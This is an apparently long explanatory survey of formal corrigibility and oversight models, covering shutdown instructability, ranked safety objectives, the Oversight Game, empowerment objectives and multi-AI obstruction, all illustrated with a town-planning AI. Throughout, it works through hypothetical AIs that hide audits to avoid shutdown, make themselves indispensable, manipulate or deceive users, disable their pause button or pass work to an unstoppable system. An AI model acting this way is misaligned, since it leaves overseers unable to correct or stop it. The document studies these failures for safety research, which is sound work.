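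This model represents the user as a fixed rule rather than as a player. The rule turns the user's taste and the chatbot's first decision into a request, much as Turner's pol turns a goal into behaviour. Carey and Everitt chose this because they were analysing the AI's decisions, and it allows for any human behaviour, including irrational behaviour. But the model can't predict how users would respond if they realised the chatbot was manipulating them, so the modeller would have to write a new rule for that.

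Diagrams make it easy to ask what would happen if the person requested shutdown, even in situations where they never would. The modeller overrides the rule that determines the request and sets it to "shut down", written do(*H* = 0), where *H* is the request and 0 stands for "shut down". In a tree, the modeller draws a "shut down" branch that the person never takes and checks what the AI does there.

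### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define three conditions, which the town's hospital contract can illustrate. Suppose the mayor's only doubt is whether the charity is close to bankruptcy. As before, the contract has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −20, and an empty plot is worth 0. The AI prepares a file on the charity, then signs the contract unless the mayor asks it to stop.

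Obedience means that the AI always shuts down if the person asks:

Pr(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1

*S* = 0 means that shutdown happens. An AI fails only this condition if it gives the mayor an honest file and agrees to stop when she asks, but has already started a copy that signs the contract anyway. A weaker version of obedience covers only the requests that people actually make. If the mayor never works on Sundays, an AI that would ignore her requests only on that day meets the weaker version but not the full one.

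Vigilance means that the person asks for shutdown whenever she needs to. More exactly, *H* = 0 whenever

E[*U* | what she knows] < E[*U* if *S* = 0 | what she knows]

Here *U* is her payoff, and the averages depend on what the AI will actually do, which may differ from what she expects. She may also ask when there is no need. Vigilance describes the person, but the AI's behaviour affects it, so the condition requires the AI to keep her vigilant. Suppose the AI includes an audit in the file when the charity is sound and leaves it out when the charity is in trouble. The mayor assumes a missing audit means there was nothing to report, so she lets the contract through. In fact, a missing audit means the contract is worth −20. This AI would have stopped if she had asked, and stopping would have done no harm, so it fails only on vigilance.

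However, the definition rules out only selective withholding. If the AI leaves the audit out of every file, the mayor can't infer anything from a missing audit, and the contract is worth 4 on average. She is then right to let it through and counts as vigilant. With the audits, she could have stopped the bad contracts and averaged 8. So an AI can meet Carey and Everitt's conditions and still withhold information to avoid shutdown, which they claim it can't.

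Caution means that shutdown leaves the person no worse off than neutral on average:

E[*U* if *S* = 0] ≥ 0

The modeller decides what counts as neutral. Without this condition, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose it first rebuilds the town's waterworks so that nobody else can run them. Shutting it down is now worth −5 to the mayor, and letting it run is worth −3. The AI would stop if she asked, and she is right not to ask, but she still ends up below zero. Caution applies only to the average outcome, so it also allows some bad shutdowns. For example, a shutdown that is worth 1 nine times out of ten and −9 the tenth time meets the condition because it averages zero.

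Carey and Everitt call an AI that meets all three conditions "shutdown instructable". Their definition resembles the 2015 account of corrigibility by Soares and colleagues, but it describes behaviour and results, while the older account partly concerns what the AI attempts. Testers can therefore check it without knowing how the AI works inside. The same AI may pass with an attentive mayor and fail with a distracted one, since vigilance depends on both the human and the AI. An AI that passes could also still manipulate people, for example into giving it more computing power while it cures cancer. A vigilant person wouldn't shut it down, because on balance it is doing good.

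### Why the three conditions guarantee a benefit

An AI that meets all three conditions gives the person an average payoff of at least 0. To prove this, Carey and Everitt first consider the situations where letting the AI run would be worse for the person than shutdown. A vigilant person asks for shutdown in these situations and an obedient AI complies, so she gets the shutdown payoff. In all other situations, she gets at least the shutdown payoff whether the AI stops or continues. Her average payoff is therefore at least the average payoff from shutdown, and caution guarantees that this isn't negative.

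With an honest file, for example, the mayor averages 8, while always shutting the AI down would give her 0.

The proof shows only that the human does no worse than neutral. If shutdown is harmless, an AI that always shuts itself down meets all three conditions but achieves nothing.

### A chatbot that gets the right result by disobeying

The chatbot can respect or manipulate its users, and then do what they ask or do the opposite. The table gives the average payoff for each combination. The last column is for users who no longer care about the conversation and just want the chatbot to obey them, so the payoff is 1 if it obeys and −1 if it disobeys.

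| Chatbot's policy | Condition it fails | Original goal | Just wants obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects, then obeys | none | 1/2 | 1 |
| Respects, then does the opposite | obedience | −1/2 | −1 |
| Manipulates, then obeys | vigilance | −1/2 | 1 |
| Manipulates, then does the opposite | obedience | 1/2 | −1 |
| Shuts down whatever the request | none | 0 | 0 |

The respectful, obedient chatbot keeps talking to users who value the conversation, who get 1, and stops for the others, who get 0, so the average is 1/2. The chatbot that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask reverses each request twice, so it stops for the same users and also scores 1/2. Carey and Everitt call a policy like this "shutdown aligned" because it shuts down whenever it should. The same proof shows that shutdown alignment and caution together guarantee a benefit without anyone having to supervise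 the AI, which is an advantage where constant supervision is impractical.

The danger appears when the user's goal changes. Once users just want obedience, the manipulating chatbot still does the opposite of every request and scores −1. Shutting down regardless scores 0, because half of the manipulated users ask for shutdown and get it, while the other half ask the chatbot to continue and don't. So an AI that shuts down at all the right times can still obstruct people. (The formula that Carey and Everitt print for the new goal can't produce a negative payoff, but scoring obedience at 1 and disobedience at −1 gives the −1 and 0 they report.)

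The manipulating chatbot succeeds at first only because it can work out each user's taste from the reversed request. Carey and Everitt prove that this approach fails if the AI remains unsure whether the person needs it to stop. If the AI is also cautious, can reliably shut itself down and doesn't shut down every time, the only way it can shut down whenever necessary is to keep the person vigilant and obey her requests.

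### Obedience and vigilance against non-obstruction

A reader named Dennis suggested in a comment on Turner's essay that corrigibility might be the only way for an AI to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt confirm a version of this. They consider changes to a person's goal and to her rule for requesting shutdown, and call an AI non-obstructive for a set of these changes if it does at least as well as shutdown after every change in the set. An AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that a person who was vigilant before the change remains so.

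Because of this restriction, the theorem doesn't cover cases where people stop paying attention for reasons of their own. For example, a user who once liked the chatbot might come to dislike it and still never think of asking it to stop.

One direction of the proof follows from the argument about benefit. Changing the AI's goal doesn't affect what it does when someone asks it to stop, so the AI remains obedient, and the person remains vigilant by assumption. The AI therefore still does at least as well as shutdown.

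For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take an AI that is disobedient or lets vigilance lapse and construct a goal under which that failure is as bad as they like. Suppose an AI ignores one shutdown request in a million. If being ignored is worth −20 million to the person who asks it to stop, that person gets −20 on average, compared with 0 if the AI always stopped.

That construction also shows how much the equivalence depends on the range of goals. Over just the town's four goals, the AI that wins the hospital money but has no off switch is non-obstructive even though it obeys nobody. The theorem strongly supports obedience when nobody can say beforehand which goals will matter, but supports it less strongly when the list of goals is short and known.

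### Shut down midway or never switched on

Turner compares the outcome of running an AI with what would happen if nobody switched it on. Carey and Everitt compare it with what would happen if the AI were shut down after its first decision, which may already have had a large effect. An AI can do well against the first baseline and badly against the second, or the reverse. In the table, the second AI wins the money for a hospital, then ignores a request to stop and makes the hospital smaller.

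| AI | Never switched on | Shut down midway | Keeps running | Obstructs, by Turner's baseline | Obstructs, by the shutdown baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes itself indispensable at the waterworks | 0 | −5 | −3 | yes | no |
| Wins the hospital money, then shrinks the hospital | 0 | 10 | 7 | no | yes |

The shutdown baseline does not detect the harm at the waterworks, just as the later comparisons did not detect the robot's open door. Under Turner's baseline, the gain from the hospital money masks the later loss.

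The baselines can be combined, because Carey and Everitt let the modeller choose the neutral level. For each goal, the modeller can set it at what the person would have had if nobody had switched the AI on. Caution then requires that stopping the AI midway leaves her no worse off on average than if she had never used it. If the AI also meets the other two conditions for every goal in Turner's set, the benefit theorem guarantees that it passes Turner's test. The waterworks AI fails caution by this standard. Few useful systems would pass easily, because a town that had relied on an AI for years would probably find any sudden shutdown disruptive.

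### Designing an AI that meets the conditions

Designers who know the conditions still need a way to build an AI that satisfies them, and Carey and Everitt assess four methods. One, utility indifference, compensates the AI with extra utility when someone asks it to stop. If the AI expects a utility of 10 from finishing its task and 0 from shutting down, a shutdown request adds 10, so it gains nothing by preventing or provoking the request. But this means the AI makes its first decision as if nobody would ever ask it to stop.

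Causal indifference corrects part of this. The AI adds up its scores in two worlds, one where the person lets it continue and one where she asks for shutdown, and ignores any influence it has over which one happens. In the shutdown world, it gets a large penalty if it keeps running.

Suppose the town's AI can do its work itself or hand it to a system that nobody can stop. The AI can also save effort by not reporting to the mayor. The penalty for failing to shut down is 100.

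| First decision | Task reward if nobody objects | Score under utility indifference | Score under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work and reports to the mayor | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Does the work without reporting | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Uses the unstoppable system without reporting | 11.5 | 11.5 | −88.5 |

Utility indifference leads the AI to hand over the work, because the compensation cancels what it would lose by being unable to stop. Causal indifference prevents that but still favours leaving the mayor uninformed. Neither method gives the AI a reason to help her decide well. Carey and Everitt prove that both methods can satisfy the conditions, though utility indifference secures only the weaker kind of obedience. But both proofs assume that an indifferent AI will keep the person vigilant, which is in doubt here.

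A third method makes the person's payoffs the AI's objective and has the AI learn what they are, as in the off-switch game. The method is meant to produce shutdown alignment. Carey and Everitt prove that it does if the AI works out what the person wants, controls its own shutdown and knows everything else the person knows, and if the person never asks for a shutdown she doesn't need.

Even then, an AI with this objective has no reason to prefer the respectful chatbot's policy to the one that manipulates and disobeys, because both score 1/2. But if the AI overestimates its ability to persuade users and they ask for what they want, the manipulative policy does the opposite and scores −1/2, while the respectful policy still scores 1/2.

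Carey and Everitt add their own method, constrained optimisation, which lets the AI pursue any reward, but only through policies that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. If such a policy exists, the method finds one by definition. But vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true payoffs. Designers who knew those payoffs could have the AI maximise them directly and would have much less need for shutdown requests. If designers specified the payoffs wrongly, the constraints would contain the same mistakes that an off switch should protect against.

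Obedience doesn't depend on the person's payoffs, but the AI still has to understand what shutdown is. Switching off abruptly could be dangerous if the AI runs an electricity network, and may achieve nothing if it has outsourced its work. Ideally, the AI would stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly.

Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes for knowing the payoffs. Other AI systems could debate a plan's merits in front of the person, and tools that inspect an AI's internal workings could help detect lies. For caution, designers could use low-impact methods such as attainable utility preservation. But the theorem requires vigilance with probability one, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short.

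### Nayebi's ranked objectives

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi tries to keep the person's payoffs out of the safety rules entirely. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an AI five separate objectives and adds up their scores, with weights that put safety ahead of the task. The weights in this table are invented, but they satisfy Nayebi's conditions if task payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and any serious side effect receives the full penalty.

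| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 7 |
| Keep the off switch working | penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that it works | 5 |
| Tell the truth | 1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Limit side effects | penalty of up to 1 | 3 |
| Do the task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Acting without approval changes the top score from 7 to −7, a loss of 14. The AI could gain at most 13 in return (8 on truthfulness, 3 on side effects and 2 on the task), so it waits. Nayebi proves that, in a single round of a game where the person and the AI each have private information, the AI's best policy is always to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid side effects, and only then to pursue the task.

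A trained AI would learn these objectives only approximately, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors. With the weights above, suppose the learned total is wrong by at most 0.01 and the AI's planning falls short of the best by 0.01. The chance that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes a side effect is then at most 7/3 × (0.01 + 4 × 0.01), or about 12%. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't necessarily help, because errors in the learned scores would probably grow too.

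The proof that people benefit still requires vigilance and caution. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* calls the vigilance assumption mild, but that assumption requires the mayor to stop every plan she should expect to be worse than shutdown. The truthfulness score doesn't fully make up for lapses in vigilance, because an AI can leave out every audit without saying anything false. Nayebi replies that the penalty for side effects would block true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. That would help with a binding contract, but not with bad advice whose effects people can reverse later.

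The guarantee for many rounds applies only to an extremely impatient AI. One of its conditions limits how much future rewards can matter, so that the AI never gains by breaking a rule now to get more reward later. Given how the weights must be ordered, this condition can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/11. For the weights given above, γ must be below 1/41. Nayebi also gives a lower limit on people's benefit over many rounds, but this limit is never above zero. It reaches zero only if the AI makes no errors and every safe round brings the largest possible payoff.

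Nayebi's claims have become more modest. The 2025 version called the framework implementable and suggested a way to estimate each score in current language models, such as using tests of factual accuracy to estimate truthfulness. The workshop version, published in February 2026, says the results are not a ready-made solution for such models.

### What no checker can decide

The ranked objectives protect people only while the AI still has them. If attackers can replace the objectives with any program, somebody has to check what the altered AI will do. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible AI and environment, whether the AI will ever break the rules of corrigibility.

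The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for all programs. Suppose a perfect safety checker existed. For any program, one could build an AI that runs it, does nothing else in the meantime and breaks a rule if the program finishes. The checker's verdict on the AI would reveal whether the program finishes. Since no checker can determine this for every program, a perfect safety checker cannot exist.

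This result rules out a single method that can check every AI over an unlimited time. Some AIs may still be simple enough to verify completely, such as one that can only approve or reject a form.

Nayebi claims that a checker can use random sampling to decide reasonably quickly whether an AI is safe for a limited number of steps, and can prove the answer to others without revealing the AI's code or its users' data. The town could then check whether its planning AI will stay within the rules for the next thousand steps. However, the formal claim is about a probability of exactly zero, which sampling can't establish. An AI that breaks a rule once in a million runs would probably complete a thousand runs without a violation, so in practice the check would show only that violations are rare.

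## Games with many turns or several AIs

The town tree covers one plot of land. Suppose the town has ten plots and repeats the same round for each. In each round, the AI makes one of its four moves, and the mayor picks from whatever she can still build. A round can go seven ways, one for each leaf after "on", so ten rounds produce 7¹⁰ leaves, or about 282 million. That tree is too large to draw, and most of it would be repetition, because many different histories leave the town in the same position.

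A Markov game avoids the repetition. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953, and it extends the Markov decision process to several players. The next state depends only on the current state, the players' actions in it and sometimes chance. If all that matters to the town is how many plots remain and how many whole millions are left in its building fund, each from 0 to 10, then 11 × 11 = 121 states are enough.

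The value of a state is the reward now plus the average value of the next state multiplied by the discount factor γ, so it includes the effect of early moves on later options. Suppose an AI can spend most of the fund on the first plot, which is worth 10 to the mayor this year and leaves her with projects worth 2 in every later year. A cheaper first project is worth 8 this year and leaves her with projects worth 4 in every later year. A modeller who drew only the first round would prefer the expensive plan. But with γ = 0.9, 2 a year is worth 20 in total and 4 a year is worth 40, so the expensive plan is worth 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 and the cheaper one 8 + 0.9 × 40 = 44.

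Each state must record everything that affects what happens next. If the AI can promise to leave the last plot to the mayor, the modeller needs separate states for "two plots left, promise made" and "two plots left, no promise". Adding enough of these details makes the model too large again.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, uses a Markov game to study an AI that must repeatedly decide whether to consult a person. The AI is already trained, and its designers can't change how it works. At each step the AI proposes an action, and an added layer of software decides whether to carry it out or ask the person. At the same moment, the person decides whether to trust the AI or oversee it.

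| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
| AI asks | The proposal goes ahead | The person can approve it, replace it or shut the AI down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the person can't stop an AI that acts without asking. They left this power out to learn what would lead an AI to ask when nobody can force it to.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which an AI that gains by asking less can't harm the person. It needs two assumptions:

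- **Potential:** the game is a Markov potential game. A single function, the potential, tracks both players' incentives. When one player changes policy and the other doesn't, that player's value changes by exactly as much as the potential does. Each player's value is therefore the potential plus a private term that depends only on the other player's policy.
- **Ask burden:** when the AI switches from asking to acting in some state, the person's private term doesn't fall.

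If the switch raises the AI's value by 2, the potential also rises by 2. The person's value changes by 2 plus the change in her private term. That change is at least 0, so she gains at least 2. The same reasoning covers a series of switches, as long as each one benefits the AI and the person's policy stays the same.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds because its conclusion follows immediately from the ask-burden condition. The change in the person's private term equals her gain minus the AI's gain, so the condition amounts to assuming that she gains at least as much as the AI whenever it stops asking. She therefore can't lose when the AI gains. An AI with the computing goal breaks the condition. When it signs the data centre contract without asking, its payoff rises from 2 to 10 and the payoff of a mayor who wants a school falls from 10 to 0.

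The guarantee also weakens quickly if the players' rewards differ a little. If each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part of at most κ per step, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI gains. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 40, while a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. The theorem doesn't cover a person who becomes complacent and stops overseeing as the AI asks less, although unwarranted trust is one of the dangers that motivated the work.

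### A shared score and a bad equilibrium

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the AI's added layer and the person the same reward. Overman and Bayati's shared reward consists only of penalties, a large one for any forbidden action and small ones for asking and for overseeing. The person has to recognise dangerous actions but doesn't need to understand the AI's task. If the penalty for forbidden actions is large enough, the best joint policy never takes one and uses as little oversight as possible. This guarantee applies to the shared reward, which may leave out things the person cares about.

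There is another gap between the best joint policy and what the players will learn. In potential games, players who each improve their own policy will approach a Nash equilibrium, but it may not be the best one. Here are the shared payoffs for a single step at which the AI proposes something forbidden, using the penalties from the paper's experiment (50 for a forbidden action, 0.1 for asking and 0.05 for overseeing):

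| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | −50 | −50.05 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.15 |

The best combination by far is for the AI to ask and the person to oversee, but there is another equilibrium in which the AI acts without asking and the person trusts it. If the person always trusts, asking achieves nothing and adds a penalty. If the AI never asks, overseeing achieves nothing. The players can easily leave this equilibrium, because the AI does better by asking once the chance that the person is overseeing exceeds 0.2%, so a little experimentation is enough. Tong makes leaving even easier by applying the oversight penalty only when the AI asks, so a person facing an AI that never asks loses nothing by being ready to oversee.

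Overman and Bayati tested the design on a simulated 15-by-15 grid divided into four rooms. They first trained an AI to walk from one corner to the opposite one. Then they froze it and made a random quarter of the open squares forbidden, always leaving a safe route. The frozen AI took an efficient path through many of the forbidden squares. When the AI asked and the simulated person oversaw, the software replaced the proposed step with a random safe one, to represent a person who could recognise danger but didn't know the way.

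The two players then learned separately over 10,000 rounds of training. At first they broke the rules often, although the AI asked often and the human often oversaw it. After about 3,500 rounds, the AI began to act without asking in safe areas, and the human began to let it. By the end, the violations had stopped, and the AI asked just before it would have entered a forbidden square. It still reached its destination, but by a longer route because some of its steps were random.

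The "person" in this experiment was a second learning program with the same reward as the AI, so the result doesn't show how a real overseer would behave after hours of harmless proposals. The players also need somewhere safe to make their early violations, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. They add that if the person's only safe answer is "do nothing", asking stops all progress and the AI may learn to avoid asking. A later version of the paper replaces both players with language models that use software tools, and also reports fewer safety violations.

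### Making human power the AI's objective

An AI in the Oversight Game keeps whatever task it was trained for. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham instead propose an AI whose only aim is to increase what people can achieve. Each possible goal is again a set of states that count as success.

The AI first works out *V*(*g*), the probability that the person would reach goal *g* if she had it, given her habits and mistakes and the AI's own policy. Her power, in bits, is:

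*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ

The sum runs over all her possible goals. The exponent ζ must be above 1, and the experiments use 2. For the town, with one goal for each outcome and a mayor who makes no mistakes, the metric gives:

| What the AI does | Sum | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over control (same as "off") | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| Empowers, with the hospital money certain | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1.58 bits |
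| Empowers, with a 60% chance of the money | 1 + 1 + 0.36 = 2.36 | 1.24 bits |
| Disempowers | 1 | 0 bits |
| Takes over | 1 | 0 bits |

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses that cover four outcomes is worth 0 bits, because the four squared probabilities are each one quarter and add up to 1. The table also shows a weakness of this measure. Ruling out the park and signing for a data centre score the same because each leaves one outcome, whereas the town's average attainable utility was far lower for the data centre takeover.

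With several people, the AI has to decide whose power matters most. Heitzig and Potham use −Σ 1/*X*, where *X* is each person's sum from the table. If two residents have two options each, the score is −(1/2 + 1/2) = −1. If the AI leaves one of them with a single option and gives the other a thousand, the score falls to −1.001, and no number of extra options for the second resident would make up for the first one's loss. Smaller trades are possible. If both have four options, taking one from the first resident and giving two to the second leaves the score unchanged. Heitzig and Potham also raise the total to an exponent slightly above 1, which discourages the AI from sacrificing people's power at one time for more at another.

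### Computing and using the metric

In a small game that never returns to an earlier state, the AI can calculate all this by backward induction. At each state, it does the following:

1. It values each action the person could take for each goal, on the assumption that the AI will later do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out by a commitment.
2. It turns those values into a prediction of what the person would do, allowing for habit and error.
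3. It values its own actions by the human power they lead to later, and chooses a policy.
4. It uses both policies to calculate the real chance of reaching each goal.
5. It converts those chances into power, combines everyone's power into one score and adds the value of later states.

A game that can loop has no last state to work backwards from, and its equations may have more than one solution. Heitzig and Potham use a learning method for such games.

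With "soft" maximisation, the AI chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best. If one action scores −1 and another −2, Heitzig and Potham's settings make it pick the better one about 97% of the time. Soft maximisation is meant to stop the AI from pushing a flawed metric to extremes. But the AI still picks the worse action about 3% of the time, which is a risk if that action is irreversible. Heitzig and Potham discuss a case where it would occasionally flip a switch that destroys the world.

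Several of the behaviours they derive are attractive. An AI that can label its buttons will do so, because the person would otherwise have to guess. It will limit how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes with longer menus. With ζ = 2 and a fairly error-prone person, the best menu has about six items. It will also ask for confirmation. If the person presses the wrong button 10% of the time and is reasonably patient, asking twice raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.90 to about 0.99.

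Other behaviours are worrying. In one example, an AI can disable its pause button and its destroy button. It usually disables only the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. But if people could do almost nothing without the AI, it disables both. As with the waterworks, the more people depend on the AI, the stronger its reason to prevent them from stopping it.

The AI may also deceive people. Suppose two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 75% chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, that person's chance is one in three and the other's is 100%. If neither does, each has a one-in-six chance. Each person does better by doing the opposite of what the other does, so if the AI is honest and neither person randomises, one cooperates and the other refuses in equilibrium. An AI that convinces each person that the other will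 refuse gets both to cooperate. The deception scores about −3.6 on the metric, higher than the honest outcome's −10. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising false beliefs about other people's behaviour, but they also say it isn't clear that such manipulation is undesirable when it increases total power.

Heitzig and Potham ran only one small experiment. A robot shared a grid of squares with one simulated person, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without a stated goal, but the grid had only one person and offered no opportunity for deception. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break their approach.

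### Assistance via empowerment, and people who want fewer options

An earlier line of work defines "empowerment" without mentioning goals. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined it as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. An agent with eight buttons has three bits of empowerment if each button reliably leads to a different result, and none if they all lead to the same result.

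This quantity is hard to calculate, so Du and colleagues used a substitute in *Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). Heitzig and Potham describe it as a measure of how widely the end states would vary if the person acted at random. The AI doesn't need a model of the person's goals, habits or mistakes, which makes the method simpler than the 2025 proposal. But the AI also has no reason to keep a menu short or label its buttons for someone who would otherwise guess.

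Du and colleagues tried a version of this on a video game in which a pilot has to land a spacecraft. They rewarded their AI copilot both for landing and for the pilot's empowerment. When they weighted empowerment too heavily, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. Landing reduces empowerment, even though the pilot wants to land, because the craft can go almost anywhere while it's in the air but not once it's on the ground.

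People often want to give up options in this way. A protester chains herself to a tree, a passenger boards a submarine, and a family spends its savings on a house. In the town, the mayor might want a covenant that forbids future councils from building on the park. An AI that maximised her options would try to talk her out of the covenant. Adjusting how far ahead the AI looks doesn't solve the problem. An AI that looks only a day ahead ignores the options she will lose next year, and one that looks decades ahead may stop her from ever spending money.

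Heitzig and Potham have a partial answer. The AI will eventually obey an irreversible order, because a choice that it never carries out isn't a real choice. It will ask for confirmation more often if it puts more weight on the future. The modeller can also include goals such as "the plot is still a park in fifty years", so that blocking the covenant would reduce the mayor's power to reach that goal. But the AI still weighs that reduction against every option the covenant would take from her, whatever she thinks of the exchange.

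They give an example in which the AI can provide a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. If she has 100 options while awake and the AI gives the future a lot of weight, it withholds the pill unless the chance of her taking it is below roughly one in a million. Many people would approve of that refusal, but the same calculation could also lead the AI to refuse commitments she has thought about carefully, because it includes the options she would lose and not her reasons.

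### Empowering one person at another's expense

Most AI assistants work for one person in a place that others share. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects the others. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, leaving her colleagues fewer ways to organise their own work. The assistant can do this without any hostile aim because its objective doesn't account for their loss.

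Yang and colleagues built small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a target square, and a new target appears whenever they reach one. Boxes can block their way. The assistant learns to increase the user's empowerment, measured here by how much the user's actual actions reveal about later states. Yang and colleagues then compare the bystander's empowerment with what it would be under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

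The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The proportion changed greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, so cramped rooms can't fully explain the loss. More capable assistants did not always do more damage. Yang and colleagues conclude that, with the right objective, greater ability might let an assistant help its user with less harm to others.

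These percentages count how often the bystander suffered any loss, even a tiny one. They also depend on the reference assistant. An assistant that moves boxes at random may block the bystander too, so comparing against one that stays still could give different figures. By this measure, a bystander who always takes the same action has no empowerment, however many options she has.

Measuring empowerment can reveal a loss that a list of reachable states would miss. Suppose the town's AI tosses a coin to decide whether to build a park or a school, and ignores the mayor. Both outcomes remain possible, but nothing she does affects which one occurs, so her empowerment is zero.

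Counting everybody's power reduces the conflict. Suppose an AI could close a road, which would give the mayor three options instead of two but leave a neighbour with one instead of two. An AI that serves only the mayor would close the road. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, closing it would lower the score from −1 to about −1.33, so an AI using the formula would leave the road open. The designers still have to include the neighbour in the sum, because the AI can't protect people its model omits.

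### Two AIs that can both ask

Adding AIs also complicates the question of when an AI will defer to people. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two AIs. Each AI can take one of two ordinary actions or let a person choose between them. The person follows a fixed rule and makes the right choice with a certain probability. The AIs are uncertain which payoffs apply. The paper calls the game corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium is for both AIs to let the person choose.

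They used Gambit to solve the game for different levels of uncertainty and human reliability. In one case, each AI had a best action that didn't depend on what the other did, but neither knew which action it was. This might describe two factory robots that are unsure which material to process. The results resembled those for a single AI, in that both robots asked the person when they were uncertain enough and the person was reliable enough.

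The pattern changed when the AIs might be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each one's best action depends on the other's. Both AIs still asked the person under some conditions, but under others, an AI became more likely to ask as the person became less reliable. If a designer replaced a careless supervisor with a better one, the AIs might therefore consult the new supervisor less. Dable-Heath and colleagues found this by calculation and don't offer a simple explanation, so a designer would have to solve the particular game to know whether the effect applies.

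Their main theorem concerns a defender and an attacker, as in network security. Only the defender can ask a person for help, and the person sees the attacker's move before advising. The defender asks for help if the expected payoff from asking is higher than from either of its own two actions. In a simple case, an AI guarding the town's network must either disconnect the waterworks or keep them online. The right action is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, and the AI is 70% sure that it should disconnect them. Disconnecting them without asking therefore has an expected payoff of 7. Asking a person who is right with probability *p* has an expected payoff of 10*p*, so the AI asks only if she is right more than 70% of the time.

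As in the off-switch game with one AI, an AI defender that is unsure which action is best will always ask a faultless person, but it gains nothing by asking someone who picks at random. It also gains nothing by asking if it knows that disconnecting the waterworks is best and is unsure only whether doing so is worth 6 or 10. Dable-Heath and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they claim that any uncertainty about the payoffs is enough to make a defender ask a faultless person. They also expect defenders to ask less when there are more actions or more attackers, because a fallible person's advice then carries less useful information.

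### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

Even if every AI passes the non-obstruction test, the group may fail it. Suppose either of two contractors could build the town's park. One AI manages road repairs and might hire the first contractor for the year. Another manages housing and might hire the second. If both contractors are busy, a mayor with the park goal has to settle for a school, which existing council staff can build. Her payoffs are:

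| | Housing AI hires nobody | Housing AI hires the second contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Roads AI hires nobody | 10 | 10 |
| Roads AI hires the first contractor | 10 | 4 |

If the modeller switches on either AI alone, the mayor still gets 10, so each AI passes when tested alone. With both on, she gets 4. The loss comes from each AI removing a spare option that the mayor needs only when the other contractor is busy, not from a hidden flaw in either AI.

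It isn't obvious which AI obstructs her. Switching off either one would bring her back to 10, so each seems responsible for the whole loss of 6, and the two impacts add up to twice the actual harm. If the housing AI arrived a year after the other and we compared her situation with conditions just before its arrival, we would attribute the loss to the housing AI alone.

Testing each AI with the other left running can also miss the harm. If the park in the example needed both contractors, either hire alone would reduce the mayor's payoff to 4. Switching off one AI would then make no difference, because the other would still make the park impossible. By this test, neither AI obstructs her.

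The modeller should therefore test the AIs together as well as separately, and compare each result with a baseline in which none is running. Ten AIs can form 1,023 groups, which is too many to examine by hand, so it makes sense to start with groups whose members compete for the same scarce resource.

The mayor's payoff also depends on how closely the AIs' decisions match. If each AI hires a contractor in 10% of years, independently of the other, both hire in 1% of years and her average payoff is 9.94. If they are copies of the same model and respond to the same fall in prices, they may both hire in the same 10% of years, which lowers her average to 9.4. Testing one AI alone would not distinguish these two cases.

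Making each AI ask permission isn't enough either, because someone has to see both requests. Suppose the roads AI asks the mayor whether it may hire the first contractor, and she agrees because the second is free. The housing AI then asks a different official whether it may hire the second, and that official agrees, assuming the first is free. The park is still lost, even though both AIs deferred to people.

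The mayor can also lose the park when both AIs care about her. Suppose each AI gets her payoff plus 1 for making its own hire. If neither can see what the other does, one equilibrium is for each to hire with probability 1/6. Hiring then has an expected payoff of 11 − 6 × 1/6 = 10, the same as holding back, so neither has a reason to change. Both hire one time in 36, although each would give up its hire to save the park. A public register of bookings would prevent this, because the housing AI could see when the first contractor was busy. It would then get 5 by hiring the second contractor and 10 by leaving that contractor free for the park.

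## Running the comparison on real AI systems

In the town example, the modeller could write down the AI's policy, what the mayor would do under each goal, and what would happen after "off". For a real AI system, someone has to estimate all three. Testers can record what the AI does, and experimenters can record how well people do with and without it. These records are enough to run the obstruction test in the situations they cover.

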